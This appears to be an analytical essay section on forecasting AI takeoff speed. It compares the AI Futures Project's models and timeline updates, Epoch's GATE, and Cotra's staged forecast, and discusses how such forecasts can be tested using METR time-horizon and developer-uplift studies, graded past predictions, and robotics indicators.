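Daniel Filan raised the same problem with Lifland in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. He asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland answered that the time horizon has to become infinite at some point because AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. He admitted that it is very hard to tell how sharply the curve bends, and that he had set the number partly by judging how much harder some jumps in task length would be than others. His argument is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually,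 but it gives very little evidence about when.

The AI Futures Project found other faults itself. The old timelines model assumed that if AI made software research twice as fast, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely, even though the easiest improvements would run out. The project says its forecasters hadn't realised they were assuming this. The code also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before AI became a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. Correcting the estimated speedup for that earlier period delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years. Other changes, including slower growth in compute and staff, added another three years.

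The takeoff forecast allowed for diminishing returns, but Lifland told AXRP that its biggest weakness was the human-only time, which is how long the work would take without AI. He said it's hard even to know how to ask about it. Nobody can observe it, because companies let their researchers use the AI they build.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one. It divides AI research into coding and *research taste*, which means choosing good experiments and learning the right lessons from them. Faster coding helps only until there are too few chips to run the experiments. As Lifland recalled, even infinitely fast coding would speed up research only about fifteenfold in the model. Better taste helps more, because a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model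 therefore come from improvements in taste.

Two numbers, β and *m*, determine whether taste alone could produce an accelerating takeoff. Making software ten times as efficient requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 10^β, and the better AI then does research 10^*m* times as fast. The next tenfold improvement therefore takes 10^(β − *m*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *m* is larger than β. If β = 1.2, each tenfold improvement takes half as long as the one before when *m* = 1.5, and about 1.6 times as long when *m* = 1. This resembles the test for software returns, in which *r* must be above 1, except that AIs can become better researchers as well as more numerous.

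The forecasters estimate β from the history of AI progress. To estimate *m*, they ask people how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones. They combine the answers with data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other skills. AI might improve at research taste much faster or slower than it did at those skills, so *m* is very uncertain.

The new model makes a fast takeoff less likely than the AI 2027 model did. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before when taste is the only thing that improves. The doublings get shorter in 38% of his simulations, and they shorten as quickly as in AI 2027 in only 17%. But the new model also lets the supply of compute grow, so AI can still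 reach superintelligence after a software explosion ends.

In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of automated coding, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, although he called it the best model available. He trusts it less on takeoff than on when coding will be automated, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more than new evidence about the inputs.

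One such disagreement is whether an early start implies a fast takeoff. Lifland thinks it does, because if coding is automated soon, it must have taken relatively little compute and research, and the remaining steps would probably take relatively little too. When he looks only at simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, the share with an explosion more aggressive than AI 2027's rises from about 17% to 35%. Kokotajlo isn't sure, because if coding took much longer to automate, companies would have far more chips by then, and AI might advance very quickly once someone found the right method. Both arguments seem reasonable, so it is hard to choose a single correlation for the model.

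### The latest medians

The AI Futures Project now forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. In Cotra's terms, this is parity for coding, so human engineers could still be useful. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also expected AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task to arrive about a year and a half sooner than they had before.

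In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again. It now estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating one of three measures: AI's time horizon, its revenue, or its *uplift* (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers).

In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them twenty times as fast. He assumes that the gain above normal speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. This gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

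| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The lower uplifts are the ends of the range that METR found in a study. METR thinks its results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. In the table, this very large disagreement about today's uplift changes the date by only about two years. The doubling time matters more as the target gets further away, and the method assumes that the doubling time stays the same until programmers are twenty times as fast.

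Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. That seems fair, but the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose the inputs. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results first, but that they may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

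The August version also assumes that the company must train each new model before using it for research, a delay that Toby Ord had emphasised. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand, so the published distribution depends on their judgment as well as on the equations. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unknown delays. He also capped takeoff in most of his simulations at two, five or ten years, chosen at random, because AI would probably speed up chip production during a long takeoff.

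All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They don't account for governments or companies deciding to slow down, so the dates the forecasters actually expect could be later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree by about as much as before. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was less than two and a half years away, and asked which milestones would settle the matter. Lifland replied that the persistent gap was "somewhat concerning", and Kokotajlo said it was increasingly causing him angst. They use the same model, have much the same evidence and have discussed the question for years, so the remaining gap is a sign of how much the answer depends on judgment.

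### GATE and the wider economy

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, builds on Davidson's but focuses on investment. In the model, people decide how much of the world's output to spend on AI. That spending lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

The biggest difference concerns software. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that in Davidson's model, more efficient software directly increases the amount of research that AI can do. In GATE, software research grows only when investors put more of the world's output into it. Suppose a company doubles its software efficiency on a fixed budget. In Davidson's model, it can immediately run twice as many AI researchers. In GATE, the gain increases research only after it has automated tasks and raised output in the wider economy.

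GATE therefore tends to predict a slower takeoff, although it predicts somewhat earlier automation than Davidson's original model did. With its median inputs, it predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. By default, GATE also limits software efficiency to 10,000 times its present level, or about 13 doublings, while Davidson's default limit is a trillionfold, or 40 doublings. Even if GATE allowed a software explosion, the explosion would end much sooner than in Davidson's model.

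The design reflects the view that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued. They pointed out that research and development accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, and that automating AI research would take such a broad range of skills that AI might automate much other work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the skills are broad, but they expect companies to automate AI research early because it is mostly cognitive work, and because the companies have plenty of data about it and a strong incentive to automate it.

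The 20% figure is weak evidence about a software explosion, since it comes from an economy in which the number of researchers grew slowly. GATE's treatment of investment is more convincing for chips and power plants, which someone has to pay for before AI can use them. The model isn't a good guide to the possibility of a software-only explosion, the question that most divides these forecasters, because its structure mostly rules one out before the calculation starts. Neither GATE's designers nor Davidson claim that their models make good predictions once automation is nearly complete.

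### Cotra's judgment

In her 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecasts three stages of AI research without using equations. She thinks AI seems very close to research adequacy, the point where it could make some progress on AI without people. She expects it within the next couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had already happened. Parity, the point where AI labour would be worth more to the field than human labour, might follow a couple of years later. She then expects research supremacy within another year, because so many AIs doing research would greatly accelerate progress.

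She expects AI production to follow, so her forecast extends to mines, chip factories and power plants. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast ends with superintelligence in data centres.

If each of Cotra's intervals is a median and any of them could turn out much longer, the median time to research supremacy would be longer than their sum of about five years, as in the three-stage example. The intervals are also harder to check than a model's output. Someone who disagrees with Davidson can change the size of the gap in his model and see how the forecast changes, but someone who thinks parity would lead to supremacy in five years instead of one can only argue with Cotra's reasoning, which depends on millions of AI researchers being able to make progress without a matching increase in chips.

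### Surveys of experts and forecasters

Surveys usually ask when a milestone will arrive, but not how long the next one would take. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap mostly shows that the respondents hadn't worked out a consistent view, so it isn't a forecast of a slow takeoff. Their answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey named a year and asked for a probability, or named a probability and asked for a year.

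Forecasting websites have given much earlier dates. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, a figure that combined predictions from two of these sites, Metaculus and Manifold. But a date for one milestone can't show how fast takeoff will be. To estimate that, researchers would have to ask survey respondents how long a second milestone will take after the first.

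A median date can also leave out the chance that AGI never arrives, which makes it earlier than the forecaster's true median. Suppose an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so their true median is later than 2050. This is the same effect as with the stage that might never happen.

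## How can forecasts of takeoff speed be tested in advance?

Until takeoff has happened, forecasters can test their forecasts of its speed only indirectly. They can check their earlier predictions about AI, measure the inputs to their models, and agree in advance on observations that would change their minds.

### Checking past predictions

The AI 2027 scenario contains many dated predictions, and its forecasters have twice compared them with what happened. For each prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 32 months at 75% of the predicted pace and after 37 months at 65%.

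The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
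| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of AI's time horizon for coding | Two different curves | 1.04 times as fast as one, 0.66 times as fast as the other |

The best SWE-bench score had been 72% when the forecasters made their prediction, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. The time horizon has two curves because the forecasters' original graph contained an error. AI coding was on schedule by the corrected curve and a third behind by the original one.

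The overall figure also depends on how the forecasters average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. The forecasters preferred the lower figures because they are more worried about what AI will be able to do with computing power than about how much of it companies will have.

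The August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% as a single figure. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier as a result. The higher figure doesn't show that AI progress had sped up, because the forecasters had dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two gradings cover different sets of predictions.

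Forecasters who grade themselves have to make many such choices, and they know which ones make them look better. Sometimes they also have to estimate the outcome. AI's effect on the speed of AI research scored only 17%, mostly because the graders had changed their estimate of the starting point, according to a reply on Second Thoughts apparently written by one of them. Suppose they first thought AI made research 1.4 times as fast in early 2025, then lowered that estimate to 1.1. If the figure later rose to 1.45, the gain would be 0.35 from the new starting point but only 0.05 from the old one.

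There is little sign that the forecasters hid their failures when they graded their own predictions. They reported that China hadn't merged its AI projects, although the scenario predicted it would, and that their largest error was overestimating public concern about AI. Grading by an outsider, with rules fixed before the results were known, would still be better evidence.

A survey run by AI Digest comes closer to that. In early 2025 it asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast was too low for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (62% against 82%), and too high for SWE-bench (88% against 81%). The largest error was in the combined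 annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was forecast at $16 billion and reached $30.4 billion.

These respondents mostly came from the AI Digest's own followers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Other experts have predicted benchmark results less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's late dates for AGI, but it doesn't show that the early dates are right.

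In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made about as accurate forecasts as people who expected them later. Someone can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmark scores are weak evidence of ability to do real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive but much less about next year's benchmark scores.

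AI 2027 predicts that takeoff will happen during 2027, so its predictions for 2025 and early 2026 describe the period before takeoff. Grading them is therefore only a limited test of its takeoff forecast, because a forecaster who expected AI research to hit a bottleneck in 2028 could have made the same predictions for that earlier period.

### Measuring the numbers in the models

A wrong input can ruin a forecast even if the rest of the model is sound. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Cotra's and Davidson's models. Cotra and Davidson both came close in predicting how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to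 a 243-fold one. Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

The input that forecasters have relied on most since then is the time horizon, which METR measures in three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take.
2. It runs an AI on each task, usually six times.
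3. It fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so an employee who knows the code might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

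The measured speed of progress depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means growth of nearly sevenfold a year rather than nearly fivefold. The models were the same, but the estimated time horizons of older ones fell and those of newer ones rose.

Such changes directly affect forecasts of takeoff. The new figures were one reason the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in April 2026. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months. METR can measure how fast time horizons are growing, but forecasters still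 have to judge how long they need to become.

METR says that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. An AI that succeeds at nearly every task in the set leaves little evidence about where it would start to fail. If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, an AI that succeeds at 90% of eight-hour tasks has odds of 9 to 1 at that length and even odds at 72 hours, which is its time horizon. If it succeeds at 95%, its odds are 19 to 1 and its time horizon is 152 hours, so a few extra successes can double the estimate.

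Each tenfold increase in task length may not add the same difficulty for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length above 30 minutes. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The rate of AI improvement can therefore change even while the length of tasks AIs can complete keeps doubling at regular intervals.

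METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI kept improving exponentially at some tasks but was weaker where the work required judgment. METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

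Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger in ordinary work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AIs complete much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. The length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

This seriously challenges forecasts that assume an AI with a time horizon of months could automate a programmer's job. But employees choose which tasks to give an AI, and they may give it harder ones as it improves. If so, its success rate could stay flat even as it became much more useful. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, but they are tidier than real work.

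### Faster tasks and faster research

Another way to measure AI's usefulness is to time people working with and without it. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That trial used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase.

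The true savings could be larger, because some people who find AI very useful stayed out of the study, and others held back tasks they weren't willing to do without it. According to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the developers and tasks. The slowdown found in the first trial is therefore out of date, but the follow-up doesn't establish a large speed-up.

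Even a precise estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers would be a poor measure of research speed, because experiments also need chips. Suppose a team has only enough chips to run 20 experiments a week, and AI cuts the coding for each one from five hours to one. The team would save 80 hours a week but still run only 20 experiments.

People also do more of a task when it takes less time. A researcher who can make a chart in one minute instead of 30 may make ten times as many, most of them unnecessary. For this reason, METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately in its survey of AI users, though it acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

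Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing research ideas. They want AI companies to track how researchers spend their time, how much computing power goes to each use, and what share of the research budget goes to equipment instead of staff. If AI were replacing researchers, the equipment share should rise and the number of researchers should stop growing. Neither change alone would prove this, since a company might just be buying more chips.

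METR has since tried to measure the speed of research at Anthropic directly. From August to October 2026, it had access to the company's staff and internal data, including test results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

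Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The result surprised some of the forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz writes that simply extrapolating the trend puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away.

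This figure warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which is where AI improves fastest, and METR says that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Still, the figure is much better evidence than the polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive. METR gave those polls very little weight.

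A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. If AI has taken over the easily automated work and bottlenecks now limit the rest, the pace should settle at around twice the old one. If the loop can sustain itself, the pace should keep rising even when chips and staff grow no faster than before. Measuring the pace every few months would help tell these cases apart, so it would test takeoff forecasts far better than another year of benchmark scores. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but wasn't confident about this.

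### Agreeing on observations beforehand

An observation can help settle a disagreement only if the two sides assign it different probabilities. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff give an event an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and people who expect a slow one give it 40%. Someone who starts with equal confidence in both views should raise their confidence in the fast view to 67% if the event happens, and lower it to 25% if it doesn't. Stating the probabilities in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

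When Clara Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would watch over the next two or three years, they largely agreed about robots. Cotra wants to track over time how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make. If nobody has built a good hand, she wants to know whether $100 million could buy one, since the obstacle might be a lack of customers rather than knowledge. She would also lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robot software stopped improving.

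Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in their number as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

Cotra also wants someone to track how automated chip and power production are, and how many people AI still needs. The table combines their indicators with the measurements of AI research. A dash marks an indicator they named without giving a current figure. They gave few numbers for their expectations, so the last two columns are partly interpretation.

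| Indicator | Latest value | Fast view predicts | Slow view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of progress, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times (October 2026) | It keeps rising without faster growth in chips | It levels off or falls |
| Length of checkable tasks that AI can do | Doubling about every 4 months | Doublings get shorter, and open-ended work catches up | Open-ended work stays far behind |
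| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | None (November 2026) | Some within a year or two | Hardly any for years |
| Time that AI saves programmers | 4–18%, very uncertain (late 2025) | Savings grow, and research speeds up with them | Savings grow, but research speeds up much less |
| Humanoid robots made per year | About 16,000 (2025) | About 200,000 by the end of 2027, many doing useful work | Growth slows because few buyers have work for them |
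| Cost and repair of humanoids | – | Both improve quickly | Robots still need frequent, expensive repairs |
| Quality of robot hands | – | Steady improvement | Little improvement outside demonstrations |
| Automation of chip and power production | – | Machines take over more tasks every year | People keep the last few per cent of the work |
| People needed to sustain today's AIs | Tens of millions (Cotra's guess) | The number falls towards thousands | The number stays in the millions or higher |

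Cotra and Lee could still draw different conclusions from the same result. Suppose that by 2029 chip factories have automated half of their remaining jobs with fixed machines, but almost nobody is buying humanoid robots. Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficient AI. Lee, who considers humanoids the real test, would see it as support for his own view. They would need to agree in advance on how to interpret that outcome.

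Forecasting questions with written rules can prevent some of these arguments, because forecasters commit to a prediction before the answer is known and someone else grades it. Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus released a set of such questions about the future of robotics alongside Epoch's April 2026 study of robot production.

But two or three years of robot data won't decide the matter. If self-sufficient AI by 2036 required factories to make 100 million humanoids a year, production would have to double about every ten and a half months, starting from 16,000 in 2025. If production didn't grow until the end of 2027, it would then have to double about every eight and a half months. That is only slightly harder, so Cotra could reasonably keep most of her confidence after two years without growth.

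The fast view also doesn't depend on early progress in robotics. If superintelligence arrives first and then designs better machines, the robot indicators could be disappointing until shortly before they change completely. Slow progress in robotics is therefore good evidence against gradual automation of industry within a decade, but much weaker evidence against a software explosion followed by a rapid industrial one. The measurements of AI research are better evidence about the software explosion.

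### What present evidence can't test

Warning may come late if takeoff is fast. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If AI went from automated coding to superintelligence in six months, a similar investigation would take almost half that time. Public benchmarks would be even more out of date, because companies can use their newest models internally before outsiders see them.

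Some claims cannot be tested in advance, even with faster measurement. No company has millions of AI researchers working on a fixed supply of chips, so forecasters have to extrapolate from teams with far fewer researchers per chip.

Forecasts of growth after full automation are even harder to test. Engineers can check some of the assumptions behind Binder's calculation, such as what a robot costs, how long it lasts and how quickly machines can build a factory. They could also build a small group of machines that makes most of its own parts. But its chips, metals and electricity would still come from an economy that uses human labour, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when every industry has to double at once. Nobody can observe in advance how much people would choose to consume in an economy that doesn't need their labour.

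The step to nanotechnology depends on two untested claims. The first is that general-purpose molecular machines can copy themselves quickly. Chemists can test individual parts and reactions now, and each success or failure is some evidence about whether the whole machine could work. The second is that a superintelligent AI could design such machines with far fewer experiments than people would need. Researchers can test today's AIs on smaller design problems, but the results are weak evidence about a system vastly more capable than any human chemist.
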